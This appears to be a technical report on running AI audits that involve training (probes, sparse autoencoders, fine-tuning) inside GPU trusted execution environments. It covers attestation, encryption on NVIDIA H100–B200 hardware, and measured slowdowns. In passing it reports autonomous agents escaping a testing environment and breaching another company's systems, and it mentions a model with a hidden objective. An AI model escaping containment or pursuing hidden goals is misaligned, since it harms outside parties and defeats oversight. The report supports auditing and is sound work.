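# Running training-heavy AI audits inside GPU trusted execution environments

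## The audits, the parties and the enclave

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that built it, by an outside party. In most audits of language models, the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers. In some, the auditor also has to train something on the model's internals, which requires using its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. The company that owns the model (the provider) will generally not hand over the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely and no contract can retrieve the copy.

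One proposed way around this is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer whose hardware keeps memory secret even from the machine's operators and produces a signed record of the software loaded inside it. If the weights and the auditor's code are combined only inside the enclave, the auditor could in principle train the model without possessing it. Public trials so far have run finished models on test questions but have not trained any. The case for training in an enclave therefore rests on speed benchmarks, arithmetic and security research, which are weaker evidence than a working example.

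### What the auditor trains

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers for each token, called activations. Training also computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes. The optimizer is the part of the training program that uses these gradients to adjust the weights.

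*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access by how much of the model it exposes. With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or next-token probabilities, and may include further training on the auditor's own data. White-box access gives the auditor all activations and gradients, and allows training the model against a loss function of the auditor's choosing.

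A probing sweep takes the least compute of the training-heavy audits. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model's reply is a lie. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Nobody knows beforehand which layer carries the information, so the auditor trains thousands of probes across layers, token positions and properties. The sweep tests whether the model's internals carry information that its text does not show. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie-detecting probes of 1,200 to 30,000 parameters on four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single hidden layer made the biggest difference, while extra queries or larger probes helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help probes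 detect kinds of lie absent from their training data. A provider could reasonably cite that result to argue for giving auditors access to only one layer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes more work. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Many of those directions correspond to recognisable concepts, so the auditor learns what the model represents without guessing the properties in advance.

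The third kind of work is fine-tuning, in which the auditor trains the model itself further. The auditor either changes all the weights or keeps them fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, usually with LoRA. The auditor can then measure what the model can do once training has removed its refusals, which Charnock and colleagues regard as a more reliable upper bound on dangerous capabilities than prompting gives.

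It is still unclear how much all this adds to an audit. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. This suggests that the extra access helps, but because the successful team had both, the result does not show how much of its success came from the weights.

Training also puts a heavier load on the machine than a benchmark does. To run a benchmark, the auditor loads the weights, feeds in a fixed set of questions, collects the scores and shuts down. A training run lasts hours or days, and the machine has to hold gradients and optimizer state as well as the weights. Optimizer state consists of the running averages that the optimizer keeps for each number it is training (two per number in Adam, the common choice). Training often needs several GPUs that exchange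 data throughout, because the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and one NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The auditor also usually has to change the code and run it again, perhaps dozens of times.

Most existing designs do not cover this. The design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) excludes training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and the security of the links between GPUs. It assumes a general-purpose program that loads and runs a model and may seldom need to change. An auditor developing an SAE needs more specialized code that trains as well as runs models, and will probably change it often.

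### Outside access in 2026

Few outsiders get access to the internals of a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field in January and found that most evaluators had only black-box access through an API and rarely if ever received internals or training data. An API is the interface that outside programs use to query a model. The deeper pilots it identified offered only API testing, some non-public documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without refusal training, a staff interview and private assurances from the company.

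Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat more positive account in *Double Blind Evals*. They report that many evaluators obtain weights for certain high-stakes work, including activation probing, but that this access tends to go to people with deep ties to the provider, such as its own employees. The two accounts are compatible if most evaluators with weights are insiders.

Auditors also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. A week may be enough for a probing sweep with tested code, but it leaves little time to debug a long training run.

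Outside investigators received only limited access even after a serious incident, in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

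### What each party fears

Three parties have something at stake: the provider, the auditor and the host. The host operates the machine and may be the provider, the auditor or a separate cloud company.

The provider mainly fears theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, rates read access to model internals as a high risk for theft and write access as a high risk for manipulation. Probes and SAEs need read access, and fine-tuning needs both. The manipulation rating probably overstates the danger here, since an auditor would fine-tune a temporary copy that no customer uses. The theft rating is harder to dismiss. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Charnock and colleagues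 also warn that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, even if the full weights don't leak. The provider therefore has to care about what leaves the enclave as well as what happens inside it.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes two concerns of the auditor alongside the provider's. One is that its tests will leak. If the provider sees the questions, they can end up in the next model's training data, and later scores will mean little. An auditor who works through the provider's API has only the provider's word that it keeps no logs. In a training audit, the exposed material would include the labelled examples for the probes or the fine-tuning data, which reveal what the auditor is looking for.

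The other is a substituted model. A provider has a commercial reason to submit a better-behaved version than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and changed the engine's behaviour. They note that an AI company would not need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place. A swap would be especially awkward for an auditor who trains probes, because the probes would train normally and score well but describe the wrong model.

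So much secrecy on the auditor's side may limit what an audit finds. After one early outside evaluation, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues agree but argue that deeper access would bring much of the same benefit while compromising independence less. That seems right for probing and SAE work, where the auditor is held back more by a lack of access to the model's internals than by a lack of advice from the provider.

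Both sides may also distrust the host. On an ordinary machine, an administrator can read whatever is in memory. Encrypting the stored weights does not prevent this, because they must be decrypted for the computation. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, is not yet practical for models of this size. An enclave instead limits where the weights exist in unencrypted form.

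### How an enclave starts

The enclave here is a confidential virtual machine on the CPU and the GPUs attached to it in confidential mode. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others, and a confidential one has memory that the host cannot read. In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU isolates its own memory from the host and encrypts its traffic with the CPU, though how much it encrypts depends on the generation of the chip. According to *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), earlier systems kept the sensitive logic in a CPU enclave and sent the heavy arithmetic to GPUs outside it. Since the H100, the whole computation can run inside the enclave.

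Trask and colleagues and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe much the same start-up, which runs roughly as follows.

1. One party starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor creates a fresh key, encrypts the machine's memory with it, and destroys the key when the machine stops. During start-up each layer of software computes a cryptographic hash of the next layer before passing control to it. Such a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all, is a measurement. The machine also generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
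2. The GPU joins. It provides signed evidence of its own state, and the CPU side sets up an encrypted channel to it.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the machine's new public key. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. This signed report, and the process of producing it, is attestation.
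4. Each party checks the report for itself. It verifies the signature, confirms that the report includes a nonce (a one-time number the party has just supplied, which rules out an old report), and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If the software is open source and builds identically every time, a party can work out those values by building it again.
5. Only then do the secrets go in. The provider's key server checks the report and releases the key to the encrypted weights, locked so that only this virtual machine can open it. The auditor sends its data over a channel tied to the same public key.

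A correct attestation report establishes which software is running, but that software could still copy the weights to the outside, so somebody has to read its code. In Trask and colleagues' scheme, code runs only after both parties approve it, and each can give the other a mock version of its model or data to develop against. The parties might need to do this only once for a benchmark, but a training audit involves dozens of revisions, so approval becomes part of the daily work unless the two sides agree on a fixed training program whose settings the auditor may vary.

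The arrangement still requires trust. Trask and colleagues argue that the host and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it. That holds only as long as the hardware withstands a host with physical access, so the choice of host matters a great deal.

### Who runs the machine

When the provider hosts the audit, the weights stay in its own building, so it only has to worry about theft through what the auditor's code is allowed to send out. The auditor now carries most of the risk, because its tests are on a machine that the provider can physically open. The hardware has to resist attacks by a company with skilled engineers and a direct interest in the result.

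When the auditor hosts the audit, the provider's weights are at risk instead of the auditor's test set. The stakes are much higher because the provider could lose control of its model, whereas a leaked test set wastes months of the auditor's work. A provider seems very unlikely to accept this risk for its best model while any doubt remains about physical attacks.

Having a cloud company host the machine is the obvious compromise, since neither party then has physical access to it. Each party must still trust the cloud company not to side with the other, and the company may be less independent than it appears. In their pilot, Trask and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind model on Google's own cloud.

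Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, and encryption cannot prevent this. Little work is lost if this happens during a benchmark, but a shutdown three days into a training run destroys all progress since the last checkpoint, the saved state from which training can resume. The checkpoint may be lost too. In the design of Trask and colleagues, the keys to anything written to disk exist only in the enclave's protected memory, so a checkpoint becomes unreadable at shutdown unless the parties have arranged for a key server to hold its key and release it to a newly attested enclave.

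## What is encrypted on H100, H200 and B200 machines

NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts all data on some links, so someone who taps the wires can't read it. In other places it isolates the data, which means the data is unencrypted but the hardware stops outside software from reading it. Where confidential mode does neither, the data is exposed unless software inside the enclave encrypts it.

The differences are easiest to see by following one batch of training text. Eight passages of 4,096 tokens take up about 130 kilobytes as token numbers. The batch starts on disk, enters CPU memory and crosses PCIe, the link between the CPU and its devices, into GPU memory. There, the activations of a single layer take up about 540 megabytes in a model that computes 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, a typical width for 70 billion parameters. If the model is split across GPUs, activations like these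 travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and in larger jobs over a network to a second machine. The table covers the H100 and H200, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation.

| Where the data is | One H100 or H200 | Eight H100s or H200s | One to eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Exposed unless software encrypts it | Exposed unless software encrypts it | Exposed unless software encrypts it |
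| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe, data | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe, commands | Contents encrypted, some bookkeeping readable | Contents encrypted, bookkeeping untested | Contents encrypted, bookkeeping untested |
| GPU memory | Isolated, in cleartext | Isolated, in cleartext | Isolated, no documented encryption |
| NVLink | Not used | Isolated, in cleartext | Encrypted |
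| Network to a second machine | Exposed unless software encrypts it | Exposed unless software encrypts it | Exposed unless software encrypts it |

Protection on disk and in CPU memory doesn't depend on NVIDIA. The CPU encrypts the enclave's memory, using TDX on Intel chips or SEV-SNP on AMD chips (each company's technology for confidential virtual machines). Disks are outside this protection, so the user has to turn on disk encryption inside the enclave, for instance with LUKS, the standard Linux tool.

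### From the CPU to the GPU

The GPU cannot read the batch directly from the enclave's private memory because the processor blocks outside devices from those pages. The driver therefore uses a bounce buffer, or staging buffer, in ordinary memory that the enclave, the GPU and the host can all read. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the transfer. The driver encrypts the batch in private memory and places the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine, the GPU unit that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. Results return by the same route in reverse.

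Asad and Grunseid observed this on a B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). While they copied 8.25 gibibytes out of the GPU, the CPU's encryption library made 17,505 decryption calls. Each call handled about 517 kilobytes, which matches the size of the bounce buffer.

The driver and the GPU need shared keys, so when the driver starts, it opens a session with the GPU under SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends a public value and both compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper who sees both values cannot compute. They then derive all the working keys from that secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the list of keys for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and found 44. Of these, 32 belong to the eight copy engines, each with separate keys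 for each direction and for user programs and the operating system.

The cipher, AES-GCM, combines the key with a counter that advances with every message. It also attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect any change to the message. The receiver uses its own count to decrypt, so decryption fails if the host records a message and sends it again.

Long training runs may exhaust the encryption counter. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the number of distinct counter values at 2^96 − 1, which no job would use up. But NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August 2025 release notes that exhausting the counter crashes the application in the eight-GPU Hopper mode, so the usable range is presumably much smaller. The usual remedy is to replace the keys during the run, but that mode does not support this, and neither did single-GPU Blackwell at that release. On an eight-GPU Hopper machine, the only way to get new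 keys is to shut the enclave down and start another, which makes a recoverable checkpoint more important. The notes give no figure for how much traffic a job can send before the counter runs out.

The keys are also lost if the driver unloads between jobs, and the GPU then cannot start a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. NVIDIA (2025) therefore tells users in its operations guide to keep the driver loaded, which matters to an auditor who runs many short training jobs in a row.

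Commands to the GPU also pass through shared memory. Many go to the GSP, a small processor on the GPU that handles setup and resource management. Gu and colleagues intercepted this traffic on an H100 and found that the driver encrypted the contents of each command but left the command queue's metadata readable, including the pointers that mark the next entry. A hostile host could track when commands were sent, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them by changing the pointers.

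They could not inspect how the driver handles kernel launches, the instructions that start individual operations on the GPU, because that part of the driver is closed source. They infer that NVIDIA must encrypt or sign this traffic too. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch takes longer in confidential mode and attribute the delay to the encrypted command channel.

### GPU memory is isolated, not encrypted

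Published accounts differ on whether the batch stays encrypted once it reaches GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that the B100, a close relative of the B200, encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted even in GPU memory. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe data being decrypted on arrival, but in one passage they also mention keys for encrypting GPU memory.

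For Hopper, the evidence clearly favours Chrapek and colleagues. In the white paper's step-by-step account, the copy engine decrypts data before the GPU processes it, and no later step encrypts it again. Gu and colleagues likewise state that code and data must be in cleartext in GPU memory while a program runs. A firewall protects them by blocking the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers. To test whether the registers were blocked, Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, four bytes at a time, as an attacker there could. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do.

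The B200 is less certain, but its memory is probably isolated rather than encrypted. NVIDIA's release notes describe single-GPU confidential mode in almost the same words for two Blackwell products, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, but only the RTX PRO 6000 entry includes a statement that traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips is encrypted. The omission doesn't prove that the B200's memory is unencrypted, but the difference makes engineering sense because wires on a circuit board are easier to tap than the B200's memory, which sits inside the same package as the processor. A provider that needs encrypted GPU memory should get written confirmation from NVIDIA.

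The lack of memory encryption matters less in practice than it sounds, because to read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe it without destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks like this from the protections it promises for confidential mode.

### How several GPUs share an enclave

In the basic mode, the enclave contains one GPU. Under its threat model, anything outside the CPU and GPU packages may be hostile, and the GPU exchanges no data directly with other GPUs. A host can run several such enclaves on one machine, each with its own GPU. This suits independent jobs, such as training separate probes on a model that fits on one GPU.

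Training across GPUs on Hopper requires a mode called Protected PCIe. It assigns all eight GPUs in the machine, and the four NVSwitch chips that route traffic between them, to a single enclave. NVIDIA doesn't support smaller groups or other arrangements. The GPUs still encrypt the traffic they exchange with the CPU, but they send data to one another in cleartext.

Chrapek and colleagues are right that NVLink is unencrypted on Hopper, but "unprotected" is a little too strong, because no other virtual machine shares the GPUs or switches, and NVIDIA says attestation also covers the switches. They also say that secure communication between H100s has to go through the host, but according to NVIDIA's operations guide, copies from one GPU to another through CPU memory fail in Protected PCIe mode.

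Protected PCIe assumes that nobody taps the wires or switches between the GPUs. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the traffic between GPUs. It suggests that such an attack would be hard because NVLink is proprietary, so analysers for it are probably scarce, and because an attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might cause errors the user would notice. The reply also calls the design an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

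Blackwell doesn't require that assumption, because its NVLink hardware encrypts traffic between GPUs. The feature arrived later than the chip, and in August 2025 NVIDIA's release notes still limited a B200 enclave to one GPU. A user later reported in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid ran training on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink in 2026.

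### One H100 or eight

A training job spread over eight H100s has weaker protection than a job on one, because its data crosses a circuit board in cleartext throughout the run. On a single GPU, data is in cleartext only inside the CPU and GPU packages. The difference matters mainly against someone with physical access, since an attacker limited to software on the host faces much the same barriers in both cases.

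A tap would reveal different data depending on how the auditor splits the work. If each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, the GPUs exchange mostly gradients. If the GPUs split each layer between them, they exchange activations. The worst case for the provider is sharded training, in which each GPU stores a slice of the weights and fetches the other slices shortly before using them. Over one training step, the links into a single GPU carry nearly the whole model. Auditors commonly use sharding for full fine-tuning because it saves the most memory.

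If the provider hosts the audit, a tap threatens only the auditor's data, but with any other host it threatens the weights.

Some audits are simplest to run on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which leaves some room for probes or a small adapter. On H100s, the same model at the same precision needs at least two GPUs, so it also needs Protected PCIe.

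### What confidential mode switches off

Several features that speed up training rely on devices reading memory directly, which an enclave is designed to prevent. NVIDIA's documents list dozens of restricted functions. These are the ones most likely to affect an audit:

- NVSwitch multicast lets one GPU send data once and have the switch deliver it to all the others. It is unavailable in Protected PCIe mode, and Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on B200s too. Collectives, the operations in which GPUs combine or exchange data, have to use other methods.
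- Pinned host buffers are areas of CPU memory locked in place so that a GPU can read them directly. A program can no longer register its own memory this way. Early release notes from NVIDIA recommend unified memory instead, which moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically and, in confidential mode, encrypts them on the way.
- GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA's operations guide lists it as unsupported.
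- In Protected PCIe mode, separate programs cannot share GPU memory through CUDA's usual mechanism, and NCCL is the only communication library that NVIDIA supports. Custom communication code may fail.
- Two ways of sharing one GPU among many small jobs, Multi-Process Service and Multi-Instance GPU, are unavailable. An auditor who planned to train many probes in parallel as separate programs would have to combine them into one.

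Standard training code should mostly run unmodified. Problems are most likely in heavily optimised code, and they will be harder to diagnose because confidential mode disables the usual profiling tools.

### Joining several machines

Losing GPUDirect RDMA matters most when a job needs more than one machine. On an ordinary cluster, the network card reads gradients directly from GPU memory. In confidential mode, the first GPU encrypts them for its CPU, which decrypts them and encrypts them again for the network. The second machine's CPU then decrypts them and encrypts them for its GPU. Confidential mode encrypts the data between each CPU and its GPU, but the auditor's software has to encrypt the network traffic. Each enclave should also check the other's attestation report before sending anything.

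Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 gigabytes per second between single-GPU machines in confidential mode, compared with 40 without it. At those rates, sending the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model once, at two bytes each, would take about 47 seconds instead of 3.5, and a training run may do this thousands of times. An adapter with 200 million weights has only 0.4 gigabytes of gradients, which would take just over a tenth of a second to send in confidential mode. Full fine-tuning across several confidential machines therefore looks impractical, but if the model fits on one machine, several machines could each run a copy and train a shared adapter. These estimates rely on an older single-GPU measurement. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, so the figure for B200s could be quite different.

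For now, the practical limit for tightly connected training is one eight-GPU machine. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, which is enough to hold the weights of a model with roughly 700 billion parameters at two bytes each but leaves little room for training. NVIDIA advertises on its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* that its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential mode to a whole rack.

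### Direct device assignment

The planned replacement for bounce buffers is TDISP, a protocol that lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device into its trusted area. Once the virtual machine has checked the GPU's identity and firmware, the GPU can read and write private CPU memory directly, without passing data through shared memory. A companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, so the driver would no longer have to encrypt each transfer in software. Gu and colleagues add that bounce buffers force developers to decide which data to protect, so removing them would also leave fewer chances to leave data unprotected by mistake.

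TDISP would not encrypt GPU memory. NVIDIA describes it only for Blackwell, so it would not help the H100 or H200. It could eventually help with networking, because the protocol covers PCIe devices in general and a network card might be admitted in the same way. Both NVIDIA and the card's maker would need to support this.

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes TDISP as an available alternative to bounce buffers in one place and as a future one in another. The second description has proved more accurate. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for driver 590 still listed only bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were still measuring bounce buffers on B200s with driver 595 and a newer Linux kernel. An auditor should assume bounce buffers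 unless the host can demonstrate a working TDISP setup, which requires support from the CPU, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them, the firmware and the driver.

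## Where the slowdown comes from

Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. The delay comes from the traffic around it, which consists of the CPU's commands to the GPU, the copies between the two, and the exchanges among several GPUs. For one training step, the cost is roughly:

> added time = (kernel launches × extra time per launch) + (bytes over PCIe ÷ encrypted bandwidth) + (extra time for exchanges between GPUs)

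This slightly overstates the cost of copying, because an ordinary copy takes time too, though usually several times less.

Some of the added time never shows up in the total, because a GPU can compute while the CPU prepares its next commands or while data is on its way. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, include this overlap in a fuller model, which they tested on a single H100. In simplified form it reads:

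> total time = (1 − α) × copying + launching + (1 − β) × computing + other costs

Here α is the fraction of the copying that overlaps with other work, and β is the fraction of the computing that overlaps with launching. If the operations are long, slower launches overlap with more of the computing, so β rises and the total running time hardly changes. If the operations are short, β reaches 1 and the GPU sits idle between commands. Confidential mode can therefore add almost no time to one program and more than double the running time of another.

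In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPU operations took only 0.48 percent longer on average in confidential mode. The other delays come mainly from memory allocation, which took between five and six times as long. Training programs mostly reuse memory they have already allocated, so this delay occurs near the start of a run.

### Kernel launches

A training step consists of hundreds or thousands of operations, and the CPU normally launches each one separately. Asad and Grunseid timed launches on a B200 with a small test program. Confidential mode raised the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds but added almost nothing to the time spent waiting for the GPU to finish.

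Gu and colleagues explain that the driver copies an operation's code to the GPU when the program starts, but every launch needs fresh arguments and a description of the work. They infer that the driver encrypts these and puts them in the staging buffer, and that a security engine on the GPU fetches, checks and decrypts them.

Encryption probably accounts for little of the delay. Yang and colleagues traced a launch on an H100 and found extra calls that allocate a buffer, convert private memory into shared memory, and pass control to the host and back. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also found that most of the extra time went to setup before the encryption. They work at Tinfoil, a company that sells AI inference in enclaves.

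The 12-microsecond figure is a minimum. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch in an enclave with eight B200s. On the B300, a later Blackwell chip, Verma and Drean measured an increase in launch time from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. They found that the overhead doubles when a Blackwell enclave grows from one GPU to several, but couldn't explain why. There was no such jump on Hopper, where launches took about twice as long as normal. Yang and colleagues measured an average increase of 42 percent on their H100.

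Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program to measure how launches affect a whole step. It imitates a language model generating text, with five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers plus one final multiplication, for about 181 launches per step. When the CPU launched every operation separately (eager mode), a step took 2,644 microseconds normally and 6,358 in confidential mode, 2.41 times as long.

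They then recorded the step as a CUDA graph, a sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can replay with a single launch. The step now took 2,500 microseconds normally and 2,589 in confidential mode, a ratio of 1.04. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so nearly all of the slowdown in eager mode came from issuing the commands.

However, the 12-microsecond constant doesn't fully explain the result. At that rate, 181 launches would add 2.2 milliseconds, but the eager step grew by 3.7 milliseconds, or 20.5 microseconds per launch. Launching a real matrix multiplication may add more time than the launch used to set the constant. For an eight-GPU Blackwell machine, 20 to 30 microseconds per launch seems a safer planning figure.

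Real software rarely achieves the 1.04. A CUDA graph works only if the same operations run in the same order on data of the same size, with no CPU decisions in between. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, breaks its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 1,179 tokens per second in confidential mode and 1,772 without it. Probing sweeps may not be able to use graphs at all, because tools that read activations during a step often rule them out.

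Training can hide launch delays much better than text generation can, because its operations take longer. For a batch of eight 4,096-token passages, or 32,768 tokens, multiplying the activations by one 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix takes about 4.4 trillion arithmetic operations. Even at its rated speed, a B200 needs about 2 milliseconds for this, more than 60 times as long as the slowest launch measured above, so the CPU can easily queue the next operations in the meantime. With short texts, small batches or very small networks, the CPU can't stay ahead of the GPU, and the launch delay reappears.

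### Copies between the CPU and the GPU

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large encrypted copies over PCIe. The encryption for each GPU runs on a single CPU core, which could encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second. Using more threads doesn't help, and with 16 threads, copies to the GPU slowed to 5.4 gigabytes per second. But several GPUs can copy in parallel, because each has its own encrypted session.

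Small copies are much less efficient because every copy takes a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds to set up. Copies of 4 kilobytes ran at only 0.13 gigabytes per second. A program that sends many small pieces should therefore combine them first.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid give the encrypted speed as 3.5 gigabytes per second, against 51.6 without confidential mode. The discrepancy probably comes from the kind of CPU memory used. Programs usually request pinned memory, which the GPU cannot read directly in confidential mode. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode reduced the speed of copies from pinned memory from 55.7 to between 4 and 11 gigabytes per second, but the speed of copies from ordinary memory only from 19.2 to 15. Asad and Grunseid's 51.6 is close to the 55.7 for pinned memory, so their 3.5 probably also came from a pinned-memory test.

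On the H100, Yang and colleagues measured copy speeds of at most 3.03 gigabytes per second, with little difference between the two kinds of memory. One core of their CPU could encrypt only 3.36 gigabytes per second, partly because they had fixed its clock speed at 2.1 gigahertz to get stable measurements. An auditor should therefore time copies on the actual machine, using both kinds of memory, before relying on these figures.

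Even the lowest of these transfer rates is high enough for ordinary training on text. The batch described above is only 130 kilobytes of token numbers, which takes well under a tenth of a millisecond to copy, and the program can send the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. Loading the weights takes longer but happens only once. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it takes about 14 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, or 40 seconds at 3.5, if all 140 gigabytes go to one GPU.

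Copying slows a program substantially when it repeatedly moves large amounts of data and cannot do other work during the transfers. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on one H100 that switched among three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode, mainly because each model loaded much faster. An audit that compares many saved versions of a model would have the same problem, as would a training run that keeps its optimizer state in CPU memory to free space on the GPU.

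Unified memory, which NVIDIA at first recommended in place of pinned buffers, is even worse. In a set of general GPU benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found that operations using unified memory in confidential mode ran 189 times slower on average than operations using ordinary copies outside it. Outside confidential mode, unified memory made them about five times slower. Auditors should avoid it for any data that the GPU reads during training.

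Confidential mode can also make a program wait while a result is copied from the GPU. Normally, the program can keep working during the copy. Asad and Grunseid found that this wait cut text generation by 34 to 39 percent with a small model on one B200, because the program reads back a token after every step. Once they moved the waiting to a separate thread, the loss fell below 1 percent in most of their tests on a 72-billion-parameter model. A training program that reads back its error after each step also has to wait, but the delay hardly matters if each step takes several seconds.

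### Exchanges between GPUs

When GPUs share a job, exchanges between them take longer because transfers run at lower bandwidth and each exchange has a fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid put the bandwidth loss on B200s at about 10 percent for collectives, but their own measurements suggest a somewhat larger loss. Bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second (16 percent) for summing numbers across four GPUs, and from 149 to 130 (13 percent) for exchanges in which every GPU sends different data to every other.

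Verma and Drean measured the fixed delay at 10 to 15 microseconds per small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Since Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted, encryption on the link cannot be the main cause. They attribute the delay to bookkeeping by the GPU's firmware, which they couldn't inspect. Large transfers kept 89 percent of their normal bandwidth on Blackwell and 94 percent on Hopper.

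Whether the lower speed or the fixed delay matters more depends on the size of the exchange. Summing the 540 megabytes of activations from one layer would take roughly 2.9 milliseconds at the normal speed and 3.5 at the encrypted speed, so the fixed delay of another 15 microseconds is negligible. For an exchange of a few kilobytes, the fixed delay accounts for nearly all of the slowdown.

The loss of NVSwitch multicast also slows collectives on Blackwell, because the switch chips can no longer do part of the addition. Verma and Drean say that Hopper keeps multicast, which would explain part of the difference between the two generations, but their claim conflicts with NVIDIA's documentation for Protected PCIe. An auditor using an H100 machine should check whether multicast is available before relying on it.

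How much of an exchange between GPUs can overlap with computing depends on how the auditor divides the work. In data parallelism, each GPU holds the whole model and can start exchanging the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of the earlier ones. In tensor parallelism, each layer is split across the GPUs, which have to combine their results before the next layer can begin, so much less of the exchange can overlap. Splitting a model across more GPUs than it needs adds to the slowdown. When Asad and Grunseid ran a large model for inference, the slowdown was about 3 percent on eight B200s and 1.5 percent on four.

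### Measurements on one GPU

With a single GPU, only kernel launches and data copies can slow the work down. Most published tests measure inference, and their results range from no measurable slowdown to a loss of more than half the throughput.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the lowest losses. On an H100 handling one request at a time, throughput fell by 6.9 percent for a model of 8 billion parameters, 4.6 percent for one of 14 billion, and not at all for one of 70 billion. But the 70-billion-parameter model, which was compressed, took about 400 milliseconds to produce each token (about 2.5 tokens per second), so a few extra milliseconds would have been hard to detect. On an H200, which ran the same model faster, the loss was 2.3 percent. Chrapek and colleagues found losses of 4 to 8 percent on the H100, and these losses shrank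 with larger batches and longer inputs.

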